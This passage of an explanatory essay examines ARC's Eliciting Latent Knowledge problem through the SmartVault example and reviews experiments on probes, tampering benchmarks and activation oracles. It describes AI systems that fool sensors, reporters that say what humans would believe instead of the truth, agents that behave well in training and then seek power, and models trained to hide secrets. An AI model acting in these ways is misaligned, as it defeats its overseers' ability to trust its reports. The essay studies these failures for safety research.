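With *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for an event that happens half the time. For one that happens once in 1,000 tries, it is at most 0.0047. That is nearly five times the true probability, so the recovered model might treat the event as impossible. The agent would have to handle more than 2,200 sub-goals before the bound fell below the event's probability. If tampering is rare, a fairly capable agent may never have had to learn about it. The planner partly offsets this, because it searches for plans that make a successful forgery likely.

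Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. However, they prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal without learning such a model.

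A larger limitation for the vault is that this theorem covers only environments the agent observes in full, where no theft could be hidden from it. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent with partial observations would have to learn about latent variables, and they make no claim about what an agent "knows" in any deeper sense.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) considers partial observation, which is harder because different hidden processes can produce the same observable behaviour on every goal the agent faces. Nayebi asks what an agent must remember to bet well on tests, each consisting of a sequence of actions and a possible result. Suppose two histories look alike on camera, but one includes a swap. The test is to heat the stone and see whether it cracks, which happens 90% of the time after a swap and 10% of the time otherwise. If the agent's success rate on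 this bet is within 5% of the best possible in each case, it can bet on the less likely result at most 5.6% of the time. Its memory must therefore differ between the two histories, because with the same memory it would bet the same way after both and choose the less likely result at least half the time after one of them.

But as Nayebi points out, no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. If the only test is what the camera shows, and the replica always looks the same as the diamond from every angle, the agent can achieve low regret without distinguishing them. The theorems therefore support the assumption best when the tampering would have visible consequences in at least some of the situations the predictor has to forecast.

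### Facts the forecast does not need

An efficient predictor may also not compute facts that don't affect its predictions. Suppose a robber tapes a photograph over the lens and only then decides whether to take the diamond. The footage is the same either way, so a predictor that computes only what it needs would not work out whether he took it. It would contain no answer to "Is the diamond still there?", even if it had everything required to work one out, such as a model of what robbers do.

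This gap matters less than it might seem, because the predictor still has to account for the photograph. Christiano and colleagues note that raters would only need to ask whether the video shows what is really happening in the room. If the answer is no, that is enough reason to reject the plan, regardless of what happened to the diamond.

Developers might want to check what a predictor has learned without relying on a theorem. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes an "inductive bias probe" for foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks). The probe repeatedly fits the model to small artificial datasets consistent with a proposed account of the world, then compares the model's extrapolations with those the account implies. For instance, if a model that forecasts planetary orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics, it should tend to extrapolate in Newtonian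 ways. Accurate orbit forecasts alone do not show that the model has learned Newtonian mechanics.

In the vault, a developer could train the predictor on a few cases whose answers depend on whether there was a swap, then see whether it extrapolates by the swap or by the appearance of the pedestal. If it extrapolates by the swap, that can be good evidence that it knows about swaps. If it extrapolates by appearance, it may know nothing about swaps, or it may know about them and have acquired a human simulator anyway, since this procedure is almost the same as training a reporter.

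ARC's proposed remedy depends on the predictor knowing what happened to the diamond. If it doesn't know, there is nothing to elicit, and the original danger to the owner remains. The predictor can forecast a convincing picture without understanding what causes it, and the planner will still choose the plan that produces that picture.

### Does the predictor have a concept of a diamond?

A predictor might have all the relevant information and still have nothing that corresponds to a human concept such as a diamond. Christiano and colleagues assume that it does have such counterparts when they describe tampering as a straightforward fact about the world, which people can discuss without philosophical difficulty. But the direct translator can exist only if the fact of tampering is also a function of the predictor's variables, which is not guaranteed.

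Christiano and colleagues consider several ways the predictor's concepts, or ontology, might fail to match people's. The predictor might represent the world in terms of atoms while people think in terms of solid objects. They find this picture useful but consider the case unlikely, and they think the right translation would probably be comparatively easy to pick out. The predictor might instead use broader concepts than people do. For example, an AI could use principles about how ideas spread to forecast social trends, and still predict well what individuals say, without representing what any individual believes.

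"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is most concerned about a messy mismatch, in which the predictor's reasoning does not divide into concepts people would recognise. It cites as evidence that the large language models of 2021 contained some structures researchers could recognise and much they could not. It allows that these models might mostly use human concepts that nobody had yet located, and that models might become harder to understand as they grew more capable.

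The natural abstraction hypothesis is more hopeful. It holds that the things people recognise as objects are patterns that carry information about many observations at once, so any good predictor would tend to learn them. For example, a scratch on the diamond in one frame helps predict thousands of later frames. More formally, a natural abstraction of observations *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ is a summary *F*(*X*) that, once known, makes most of them approximately independent of one another.

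This could help expose a fake diamond. If knowing about a scratch in the early frames would not help the predictor predict the later ones, then the diamond in the later frames is a different object in the predictor's model. A replica that copies every scratch would defeat this check. The basic mathematics also yields a single summary that mixes the diamond, the wall and the lighting, so a researcher would still need a way to separate them.

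Even a predictor that tracks the same object as a person may track it very differently. One port official might follow a ship by radar, relying on the fact that ships move continuously, while another uses timetables and freight contracts, relying on shipping companies to mostly keep their promises. Both can locate the ship, but their models share little else, and someone who knew only one model would struggle to find "the ship" in the other. If a predictor's model overlapped too little with a person's, the person could not tell a direct translator from a human simulator without already knowing what the predictor knows.

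Any solution therefore requires some overlap. If the predictor had no concept of a diamond, there would be no direct translator for training to find. Training could still fail by producing a human simulator, which needs only the footage and the actions, and the predictor must represent those in any case.

Between these extremes, a translation exists but is very long. Christiano and colleagues compare this with interpretability. If a single neuron represented the diamond's presence, a researcher could find it and read it, taking care not to pick one that represents what people believe. The task is hard when the concept is a complicated function of the network's internals, perhaps more complicated than the predictor itself. An elaborate enough translation can then create the structure that the researcher hoped to find in the network.

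### A predictor that reasons like a Bayes net

The Bayes net describes what the trained network might compute, and Christiano and colleagues expect real networks to be messier. A trained predictor might rely on shortcuts and correlations, use different models in different situations, reason deductively, or learn while it runs.

The worst-case standard requires only that a predictor could work by doing inference in a Bayes net. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes Bayes nets as a plausible way to reason about some parts of the world some of the time, and says a realistic predictor would probably use something like this inference among its other strategies. The paper argues that it would be strange for a method to succeed on the whole mix of strategies but fail on one of the simplest, particularly when the direct translator shows what honesty would look like in the Bayes net case.

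This is a good reason to distrust a method that fails the test, but such a method could still work in practice if it depends on some regularity that trained networks have and Bayes nets lack. Christiano and colleagues don't expect the messiness of trained networks to help an honest reporter, though they allow that it could delay a method's failure until models are larger. They give what they call a caricature, in which a method that works on Bayes nets with up to 10⁹ parameters might work on a messy AI with up to 10¹², because most of the AI's parameters would not belong to any single model of the world.

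Passing the test would not be enough. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" reports that similar counterexamples apply to other simple predictors, including one that makes deductions in propositional logic. A method that handled all the simple cases would then be tested on messier ones and eventually in experiments.

The claim about the predictor's knowledge depends more on the Bayes net than the argument about labels does. In the test case, the predictor computes probabilities for every node, so it has a value for the diamond's presence even when a photograph covers the lens. A network that computes only what it needs to predict the footage might not have one. But the two reporters have equal loss on easy cases whatever the predictor's internal structure, provided that both reporters exist and the labels are correct. Without the Bayes net, the direct translator would have no exact definition, and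 comparing the lengths of the two reporters' descriptions would be guesswork.

### Predictors with aims of their own

The discussion so far assumes that the predictor only forecasts. Training might instead produce a network that itself learns, searches or pursues goals, a possibility Christiano and colleagues call learned optimization. They treat it as the second main difficulty in ELK, alongside the mismatch of concepts, and discuss it in an appendix whose conclusions they describe as preliminary.

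In the first case, the predictor has no goals beyond good forecasts. It encounters an unfamiliar lock and, to save time, trains a small model of it. The small model may have latent knowledge of its own, for instance that a certain sequence of turns leaves the lock open. To report this, the reporter has to solve a miniature version of ELK by training an inner reporter for the small model. But it might use ordinary gradient descent and find an inner reporter that answers as a person would, since those answers also fit the labels. The reporter would then contain a human simulator, even if the developers had avoided training the reporter itself to be one.

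In the second case, the predictor has something like a pen and paper, and uses an inner model to choose which calculations to write down. Knowledge can arise in both the inner model and the written procedure. In an extreme version, the procedure is a new AI that the predictor has designed.

The appendix sketches three responses. Developers could train the system to point out the inner learner to people, who would apply ELK to it directly and use the results to train the outer reporter. They could require the reporter to give evidence for each answer, such as a demonstration that the answer came from the fastest function that does well on the training questions. Or they could take no special measures and hope that a method that works on the outer predictor also works on the inner learner. Christiano and colleagues are sceptical of the third response when the inner learner reasons about how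 to achieve a low loss, because a capable system may recognise inputs that could not have come from training and behave differently on them.

The most worrying possibility is an agent that behaves well in training because this serves some other goal, and then seeks power once it is deployed. Christiano's interest in the problem began with a failure of this kind. Christiano and colleagues think the techniques needed for ELK might help here too, since both problems call for a way to favour an honest system over a dishonest one with the same training loss. They are less hopeful about their existing methods, which they expect would "almost certainly break down" if applied to a large model with learned optimization.

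Assuming that the predictor has no aims makes the negative results stronger. If a training method can produce a dishonest reporter even when the predictor has no motive to deceive, giving the predictor a motive would not fix the method. But a method that worked on the simple predictor might still fail on one with goals. Christiano and colleagues could not say whether the mismatch of concepts accounts for 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%. They also distrust research that studies one of the two problems by assuming the other is solved, because the boundary between the problems is vague and such research could miss something important.

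### When one output does both jobs

In the SmartVault example, dishonesty appears as a conflict between the predictor's forecast and the reporter's answer. These outputs are less separate inside the network, because a human simulator could reuse what the predictor has learned about people. Christiano and colleagues set this complication aside. They consider a reporter that learns to simulate people on its own to be the harder and more general case, because blocking the reuse would not prevent it.

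A language model that already answers questions doesn't have a separate predictor and reporter. It is trained mainly to predict text, much of it written by people, so it can imitate human answers before anyone trains it to report anything. Its answers might express what it has worked out or what a person would say, and Christiano and colleagues expect it to become increasingly unclear which. There is also no predicted video to compare with the answer, so evidence of knowledge has to come from elsewhere. If a model answers that a program has no bugs but, in another task, writes an input that exploits one, that input suggests the model knew about the bug. Researchers can restore part of the vault's structure by training a separate reporter on the model's internal activations. ARC's formal statement of the problem still applies.

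## What does the setup assume about the labelers and the training data?

Even if the predictor represents what happened to the diamond, the reporter learns to describe it only from labeled examples. The SmartVault story therefore also makes assumptions about the labelers and the recordings they label. Some of these assumptions make an honest reporter easier to train than it would be in a real project, and others make it harder.

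### What labelers see and how they answer

The labelers see only the early footage, the actions and the later footage. In this respect the thought experiment is harder than a real project, where a security firm could also read door logs, question the guards or wait to see whether the diamond turned up at an auction.

The setup also assumes that the labelers are sincere and attentive, so they don't take bribes or rush through recordings. Researchers who pay people for judgments cannot take this for granted. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked programmers to check short pieces of code. They excluded 20 of 106 submissions because the participants failed attention checks or did not meet the entry criteria. Random mistakes would favour neither reporter, but careless labelers may tend to make the same kind of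 mistake. Programmers who caught a faulty piece of code took 123 seconds on average, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97. If hurried people tend to approve what they see, a reporter can learn to predict that.

Christiano and colleagues also assume that everyone involved reasons with the same Bayes net. They note that when people understand different things, developers can do better by having each person label the cases they understand. A locksmith might recognise a picked lock, and a programmer a hacked camera. Developers could also use disagreements to identify doubtful labels. The assumption leaves out the noise that real people add when they get tired or change their standards, but on balance it probably makes the problem harder, because the human simulator has only one compact net to imitate. A hundred people with different habits would take longer to describe.

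Finally, the labeler and the reporter have to mean the same thing by a question. This is simple when the question is whether a diamond is on a pedestal, but it can be harder for other questions. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who blame the flu on miasma, or bad air, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should answer that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern people call miasma. If a poisoner targeted the guests one by one, the AI should answer that miasma was absent, even though people would conclude the opposite. Christiano and colleagues would not count a mistake here against a training method, because the idea of miasma is too poor to settle such questions.

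Ordinary rating tasks have a milder version of the problem. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) had raters check the accuracy of sentences. They could choose "Accurate", "Inaccurate", "Unsupported", "Disputed" or "Doesn't require attribution", and the analysis counted the last three as "Inaccurate". A rater who thought a sentence needed no source may not have meant that it was false. A reporter trained on the merged labels would learn this way of counting along with the facts. The SmartVault setup makes the problem easier by assuming that everyone means the same thing by a label.

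### Being sure and being right

The baseline depends most on the labelers' sense of their own certainty, because they label a recording only when they are sure what happened. This excludes recordings they find doubtful, but a recording of a hidden theft that nobody suspects still enters the training set as an easy case labeled "safe".

A stricter threshold may not help, as the hidden swap in the miniature vault shows. The labeler was 99% sure the diamond was there, and might be just as sure about an ordinary recording in which nothing went wrong, so no threshold would separate the two. To skip the swap, the labeler would need a different rule, such as "label only recordings in which you understand every action". They would then have to judge their own understanding, which is a different skill from judging whether a diamond looks safe.

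Good calibration is not enough either. If labelers are right 99% of the time when they say they are 99% sure, a million such labels would still contain about 10,000 mistakes.

Several recent experiments measured how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy when they check what AI systems produce. Kaufman and colleagues tested 86 programmers on assertions, lines of code that raise an error if a function's result breaks a stated condition. Two older language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, had written the assertions, one correct and one incorrect for each of 26 short Python functions. Each programmer judged ten assertions and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Average confidence was about 4 for both correct and incorrect assertions, whether or not the programmer judged them rightly, so discarding the less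 confident answers would have removed few of the mistakes. More experienced programmers did no better.

The largest gap came from a function that lists the elements two lists have in common, without repeats. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the faulty assertion requires [1, 1]. About 92% of the programmers who saw the correct assertion accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the faulty one rejected it.

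Written explanations accompanied some assertions but did not help overall. When the explanation left out part of what the assertion required, accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 62.7% with no explanation, though Kaufman and colleagues treat this difference as anecdotal. Confidence still rose from 3.99 to 4.25. This casts doubt on the rule about understanding every action, because an incomplete explanation of a plan could persuade labelers that they understood all of it.

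Kaufman and colleagues designed the experiment to test explanations and noticed the gap between correct and incorrect assertions only afterwards, so that result is exploratory. They also deliberately made half of the assertions wrong, and about 41% of the assertions that programmers accepted were wrong. If only one assertion in 100 had been wrong and programmers had judged in the same way, about 0.7% of the accepted assertions would have been wrong. The number of bad labels therefore depends as much on how many bad cases reach the labelers as on how well the labelers judge them.

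*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested lay people on a task closer to the vault's camera, which was to tell real photographs from AI-generated images that might serve as legal evidence. Accuracy rose with confidence, from about 30% at level 2 of a seven-point scale to 82% at level 7, which still left 18% of the most confident answers wrong. An option to skip does little good if people seldom use it on the images that fool them, and participants answered "Unsure" in only 5.4% of trials. Of those 146 answers, 94 concerned real photographs and only 52 concerned fakes.

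People can be less accurate when they are more confident. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants read pairs of texts, picked the one they thought a human had written, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Participants who received no feedback were right less often when they were more confident, while among those who received feedback, confidence of about 5 or more went with higher accuracy. Average confidence was almost the same in the two groups, 4.3 and 4.2, so feedback seems to have changed which answers people felt sure of rather than how sure they felt overall. But giving feedback requires knowing the right answer, and nobody knows it for the hard cases in the vault.

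Keeping only the labels that labelers are certain about may also skew the training data. The software engineering students in *Beyond Correctness* (2026) rated 962 AI outputs, calling 790 of them perfect and reporting serious errors in only five. The same student's confidence was 0.43 points lower for outputs with minor flaws than for seemingly perfect ones. No one independently checked the ratings, so they don't measure accuracy. But they suggest that labelers who keep only their surest judgments would keep too many "all is well" labels and drop many recordings where they had noticed something odd.

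The accuracy figures would be a poor estimate of the error rate in ARC's training set, because the researchers deliberately included difficult items, while ARC's labelers watch a weak AI and can skip as much as they like. But the experiments do cast doubt on the idea that labelers can keep hard cases out by labeling only when they feel certain.

### Repairing wrong labels

Christiano and colleagues know that labels will contain mistakes, and an appendix to their report suggests four ways to deal with them.

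The first is a more forgiving score, for which the developers generate an alternative to each answer and ask a person to compare the two. The answer gets a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse and 0 otherwise, so the reporter gains nothing by copying a labeler's arbitrary choices. This is harder to apply to probabilities. If the diamond stayed in the room, it isn't obvious that a reporter that gave this a 10% chance was unambiguously worse than one that gave it 90%. Developers can avoid this problem by drawing many possible outcomes from the predictor and having the reporter answer "yes" or "no" about each. The forgiving score does not help when labelers are confidently wrong. A labeler fooled by a replica will judge "the diamond is gone" unambiguously worse than "the diamond is there", so the honest reporter will get a loss of 1.

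The second suggestion is to train an AI critic to point out ways in which the labeler might be wrong. The labeler would skip the recording if the criticism raised enough doubt. This should remove bad labels, though it can also discard good ones. Christiano and colleagues expect the critic's task to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and people's judgments. They say a target of one error in a billion "does not seem extraordinary" for labelers with such help.

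The experiment with assertions gives mixed evidence about this. Its explanations did not help people, but they only described the code and did not point out faults in it. In a follow-up study, ten programmers thought aloud as they worked. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, they worked through an example on which it failed. A critic that supplied such examples might help much more than a description. The opposite danger is a critic so persuasive that it can make people doubt anything, which would leave no labels at all. Christiano and colleagues hope to prevent that with methods such as debate or iterated amplification.

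Another approach is to train the reporter with fewer labels. If 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, the developers could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. But speeding up learning might favour the wrong reporter. For instance, a reporter that shares more of the predictor's network might learn quickly by reusing the predictor's model of people. Christiano and colleagues also expect the hardest versions of the problem to require a lot of data, because the honest reporter is complicated in those versions.

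The last suggestion is to find the few harmful labels. This requires situations in which a direct translator and a human simulator would disagree, though those situations do not need labels. Developers can use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's later behaviour, to find the examples that push the reporter towards the simulator's answers. They then relabel those examples more carefully or delete them. The method works best when mistakes are rare and training otherwise favours the direct translator, because a few mistakes will stand out.

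### A training set from a weak AI

The setup makes the problem easier by assuming that a weak AI can produce as many easy cases as the developers want. Producing the recordings may well take little effort, but labeling them takes a long time. The programmers in the assertion experiment spent an average of 133.5 seconds on each question. At that pace, 10,000 labels would take one person about nine weeks. A billion, the size of one dataset that Christiano and colleagues mention, would take about 18,500 working years.

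The setup also assumes that the recordings include some obvious tampering. These recordings rule out a reporter even cruder than the human simulator, one that answers "yes" whenever the image contains a diamond. Suppose the vault's robot arm holds a photograph of the diamond up to the lens in full view, and the action list shows the arm taking the real diamond away. The labeler, the human simulator and the direct translator all answer "no", but the crude reporter answers "yes" and gets a high loss. A real project could easily stage scenes like this, so the assumption matters little.

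A much larger assumption is that the recordings contain no undetected tampering. Nobody can confirm this by watching them, because a viewer would by definition miss such tampering. The assumption has to rest on the AI being weak. A convincing forgery requires so many correct details that a weak planner is unlikely to produce one by accident.

That assurance weakens if the developers train in rounds on increasingly sophisticated plans, which Christiano and colleagues expect may be necessary for the predictor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weak AI produces an undetectable forgery once in 100 million recordings, and a stronger one once in 10,000. A million recordings from the weak AI will probably contain none, while a million from the stronger AI will contain about 100. If the labelers confidently mark each of those as safe, the honest reporter falls about 660 bits behind the human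 simulator, using the earlier figure of 6.6 bits per mistake. Training on the stronger AI's recordings therefore adds difficult plans that the weak AI's recordings leave out, but it also makes the labels less accurate.

The hard cases in the thought experiment also differ in kind from the easy ones, because a much stronger planner produces them. The problem would be easier if the AI improved gradually, because the project might then see flawed tampering, such as a photograph taped slightly crooked over a camera or a replica diamond with the wrong sparkle, and could learn from it before the AI was able to forge perfectly. A project that attached its reporter to a far stronger planner in one step would get no such warning.

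### Which assumptions favour which side

| Assumption | Compared with a real project | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers see only the video and the actions | Harder | Real owners have logs, witnesses and later discoveries |
| Labelers are sincere and attentive | Easier | Real labelers hurry, tire and guess |
| Labelers share one stable model of the world | Probably harder | One model is easier to simulate than many |
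| Labeler and reporter mean the same by a question | Easier | Real categories are vague, and analysts merge them |
| Labelers know when they are sure | Much easier | People are often confidently wrong about AI output |
| A weak AI supplies plenty of easy cases | Easier | Careful labels take time |
| Easy cases include obvious tampering | About the same | Developers can stage it |
| Easy cases include no undetected tampering | Easier | Nobody can verify this from the recordings |
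| Hard cases differ in kind | Harder | Gradual progress would supply intermediate cases |
| No hard case has a label | Harder | Developers can find out the truth about some of them |

ARC assumes that the labels contain no errors, even though this makes it harder to show that the baseline can fail. It could reasonably have assumed ordinary, fallible labelers, whose predictable mistakes would favour the human simulator. ARC argues that training could still produce the wrong reporter without those mistakes, so a critic can't answer the argument by proposing better annotators.

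The lack of labeled hard cases favours the pessimist, because correct labels for some of them would be evidence against the original human simulator.

The labelers are told to label only what they are certain of. This removes most mistakes, but it also removes every case where the direct translator and the human simulator would answer differently. Relaxing the instruction would add some hard cases, but the labelers would judge them from the same footage and make the mistakes that the human simulator predicts. Distinguishing the two reporters requires labels based on something other than the labelers' impression of the video.

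### A few trusted labels on hard cases

Such labels already exist in some fields. Kaufman and colleagues knew that their faulty assertions were faulty because a single input can prove it. Nine out of ten programmers missed the problem with the repeated elements, but the example with [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] proves that the assertion is wrong. This is possible wherever confirming a fault is much easier than noticing it. Other projects get their labels from better judges. The sentences in *Human-AI Complementarity* had "golden" labels from high-quality raters, which the researchers used to score people recruited online with no particular skill at checking facts. Golden labels are still human judgments, so they can be wrong where even the best raters are fooled.

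A few trusted labels could strongly affect training if there were equally few mistakes. Each correct label on the hidden swap multiplies the odds in favour of the direct translator by 98, so six of them would outweigh the five wrong labels in the earlier example. But at the same error rate, a million ordinary labels would contain 5,000 mistakes, and the developers would need about as many trusted labels to balance them. They could give each trusted label more weight, but a reporter might still learn to predict whatever procedure produced those labels, as it could with inspections.

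Developers might get more from a small number of hidden thefts by keeping them out of training and using them as a test. A reporter that simulates the labelers would call every hidden theft in the test safe, so even one could expose it. Passing is weaker evidence, because a reporter that catches all of 20 hidden thefts could still miss up to about 14% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cases. Neither limit applies to kinds of theft that the test left out, and a planner that searches for high scores will tend to find those.

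Trusted cases could also serve as practice for the labelers. The experiment with pairs of texts suggests that people who get feedback on practice cases may become better at recognising when they are likely to be right. That would make the instruction to skip doubtful recordings more useful, at least for tampering that resembles the practice cases.

Some of these labels would arrive late. Friedl and colleagues point out that better tools can make a latent fact observable, and that developers may pursue such tools to give better feedback. They doubt, however, that every fact of interest will ever become observable. When Galle found Neptune with his telescope, he also found that its calculated position was off by one degree. Similarly, a thief's confession could supply the right label for a recording made years before. But confessions and recovered diamonds reveal only some thefts, and the best-hidden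 ones would stay labeled "safe".

Independent instruments can supply labels sooner. In another example from Friedl and colleagues, the wind gauge at a weather station jams and always shows "no wind", while the AI's reward depends on observations from a different station. An AI that adapts well will stop repeating the jammed reading and estimate the wind from its other measurements. This works because the fault affected only one gauge, but a planner that gains from tampering might interfere with both.

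Developers would benefit most from labels on the strong planner's own plans, but they cannot get these before they build the planner. Until then, they can label only the tampering that people or weaker AI systems manage to devise. Once it is built, they could run some of its plans in a test vault with a worthless stone and send in an inspector, which would produce trusted labels for any tampering the inspector can detect. They will never have trusted labels for tampering that nobody could ever uncover.

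In practice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters on different data, including "a small amount of extremely careful data", and reject a plan if any reporter reported tampering. They reason that a reporter that does well in training but fails on hard cases will most likely fail by agreeing with people, so an alarming answer that no person would have given deserves attention even if only a few reporters give it. This reasoning fails if anyone trains the reporters to raise alarms or to differ for the sake of it. The developers could use trusted labels on hidden thefts to measure how often at least one reporter raises the alarm, and labels on safe but strange-looking plans to measure how often the alarm is false.

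## What have experiments with the same structure found?

Developers can measure how well a reporter does on hidden thefts only if they know the right answers, and with a real superhuman vault nobody would know them. Experimenters therefore build substitutes. They know the truth themselves, a language model plays the predictor, and some other party in the setup gets the hard cases wrong. A fair test of ARC's argument needs four things:

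- The model holds the truth about the hard cases. Otherwise there is nothing to translate.
- The reporter trains only on easy or trusted cases, where the truth and the human-style answer agree.
- The human-style answer is wrong on the hard cases.
- The experimenters know the truth about the hard cases but use it only to score the reporter.

Experimenters can check the first condition by training a comparison reporter directly on the true answers. If even this reporter does badly, the model may not contain those answers.

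Some real tasks meet the last two conditions. For *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five annotators labeled examples from a task at which pretrained language models far outperform people. Their labels were perfectly consistent but correct on only 60% of the test examples. Most experimenters instead add errors to the labels deliberately.

### Alice and Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley et al., 2023) describes models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so for 34 + 21 Alice accepts 55 and Bob accepts 65. In another task, the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second, and Bob goes only by whether the second contains a word such as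 "not". Mallen and colleagues used artificial errors because nobody could supply the true answers for scoring in fields where experts really do struggle. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models.

Their reporters were linear probes. A probe uses learned weights to add up the activations of one layer into a single score for "true". Activations are the numbers the network computes at that layer as it reads a prompt. In the main experiment, the probes were trained on Alice's cases from the easiest quarter of the questions and tested on Bob's cases from the hardest quarter. The training labels fit both "give the correct answer" and "predict what the model will output", because the two rules agree whenever the prompt names Alice.

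The score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best kind of probe averaged 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe that learned Bob's wrong labels scored 0.53, and one that learned the true answers scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best probe closed about 75% of the gap between those two scores, even though predicting the model's output instead would also have fit its training labels.

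Results varied a good deal around the average. The same kind of probe closed 92% of the gap on the sentiment of reviews but only 40% on science questions. Probes on middle layers tended to track the truth, while those on later layers, closer to the output, sometimes gave Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues propose choosing the earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best one on the training distribution. A developer can apply this rule without labels on hard cases, though Mallen and colleagues arrived at it partly by seeing how the layers did on such cases.

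They also tested methods that find the probe's direction without labels. One, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. It closed 54% of the gap when it trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when it trained on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. With one of the base models, varying the wording of the prompts reduced the share of the gap that CCS closed from 67% to about zero, while the best labeled method fell only from 87% to 83%.

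Another kind of reporter raises an alarm instead of answering questions. It learns the usual pattern of probe scores across all layers on Alice's easy questions and flags cases far from that pattern. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. In the vault, the owner could reject a plan because of such an alarm without learning what was wrong with it.

This experiment is easier than the SmartVault problem in one important respect: Alice, who supplies the training labels, is right about hard questions too. A probe that reads off what Alice would answer therefore passes the test. ARC's labeler is wrong about hidden thefts, so a reporter that simulates the labeler fails. The experiment shows that a probe can ignore what the model is about to output, but not that it will ignore the beliefs of the person who labeled its training data.

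### A vault written in Python

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) copied the SmartVault more literally in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Their first dataset consists of short Python programs in which a list, the vault, starts out containing a diamond. A protector and a robber act on the vault, and then three sensors report the greatest shine in it, the greatest hardness, and whether its printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector rewrites the vault's code so that the shine and text sensors always give a diamond's readings. The robber then takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, so all three sensors still indicate a diamond.

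A model first learns to predict the sensor readings. Its training data include 5,000 trusted programs, on which the sensors are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs the theft fools every sensor, but the training data don't mark which ones. AUROC then measures how often a reporter rates a program with a real diamond above one in which the theft fools the sensors. This setup matches the vault better than the Alice and Bob setup does, because its labels come from a source that is right on the easy cases and wrong on the hard ones.

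ARC's baseline corresponds to training on the trusted programs alone. Roger and colleagues also tried techniques that use the untrusted readings without knowing whether they are correct. One trains a probe on cases where the sensors disagree about the diamond, which probably means that tampering fooled only some of them. The probe can learn from these cases what tampering looks like in the activations. Another technique deletes the information that best separates "all sensors positive" from everything else, then trains a probe on the trusted programs in the hope that it will detect the diamond rather than the positive readings.

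Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the Python vault. It is unclear how well they did, because Roger and colleagues write in one place that the four come close to the performance of a probe trained on the truth, and in another that none of them does.

The baseline did much worse on a second dataset, of stories written by the language model GPT-4 about an AI with a profit target. An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and analyses the transactions. In some stories the AI forges the website and deceives the auditor. In others it makes real money by hacking or forgery, which sounds like tampering but isn't. Probes trained only on the simple, trusted stories scored well below 0.5, meaning they rated faked profits above real ones more often than not. A probe trained on the true outcomes was nearly perfect, so the probed model evidently contained the information, but training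 on trusted cases taught the probes to detect something else. However, GPT-4 also supplied the "true" outcomes, so they reflect one model's interpretation of the stories.

On a third dataset, about whether a program is correct or merely passes its tests, no technique beat the simplest baselines. This failure is harder to interpret because the model predicted the test results rather poorly, with an AUROC of 0.77, and may have lacked latent knowledge of which programs were wrong.

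### Describing the evaluator to the model

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* uses no separate reporter. In its arithmetic experiment, the original model accepted 47.4% of users' wrong sums on average, and the trained model accepted 21.6% when the prompt described a strict evaluator. Training without accurate descriptions barely changed the rate, which was 47.9% with no descriptions and 47.6% with descriptions that did not match the rewards.

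Even in the runs where the model learned to follow the description, the rewards partly supported honesty. Rejecting a wrong sum earned 1 point and agreeing with it earned *s* points, where *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so the honest answer earned more whenever *s* was below 1. The developers of a SmartVault cannot reward honesty about a hidden theft in this way. The experiment tests extrapolation from lenient to strict evaluators, on sums that are easy for everyone.

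A second experiment trained a model on political articles with four different slants, each labeled with its slant, and then asked for unbiased ones. An automated grader judged 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. But the model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented only part of the drop caused by the biased articles.

### Reporters that answer in words

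Among recent systems, the activation oracle is the closest to ARC's reporter. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a copy of a language model to take another model's activations and a question as input and answer in ordinary language. They train the oracle on about a million examples with answers that are easy to check. These include questions about instructions the other model received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions about which words came just before or after.

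The hard cases are models trained to conceal information. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes one type, trained to give hints about a word without ever stating it. On models of this kind, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the network's internals. On models that follow an encoded instruction and conceal it, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%.

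Cruder methods remain competitive. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, a later study of secret-keeping models, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) got the best results by writing the start of a text and letting the model complete it, which requires no access to activations. The oracle matched or beat the best method of this sort on two of three tasks. An owner might be wary of relying on this method because it works when a model completes text carelessly, whereas the worry about a reporter is that it has learned the wrong rule.

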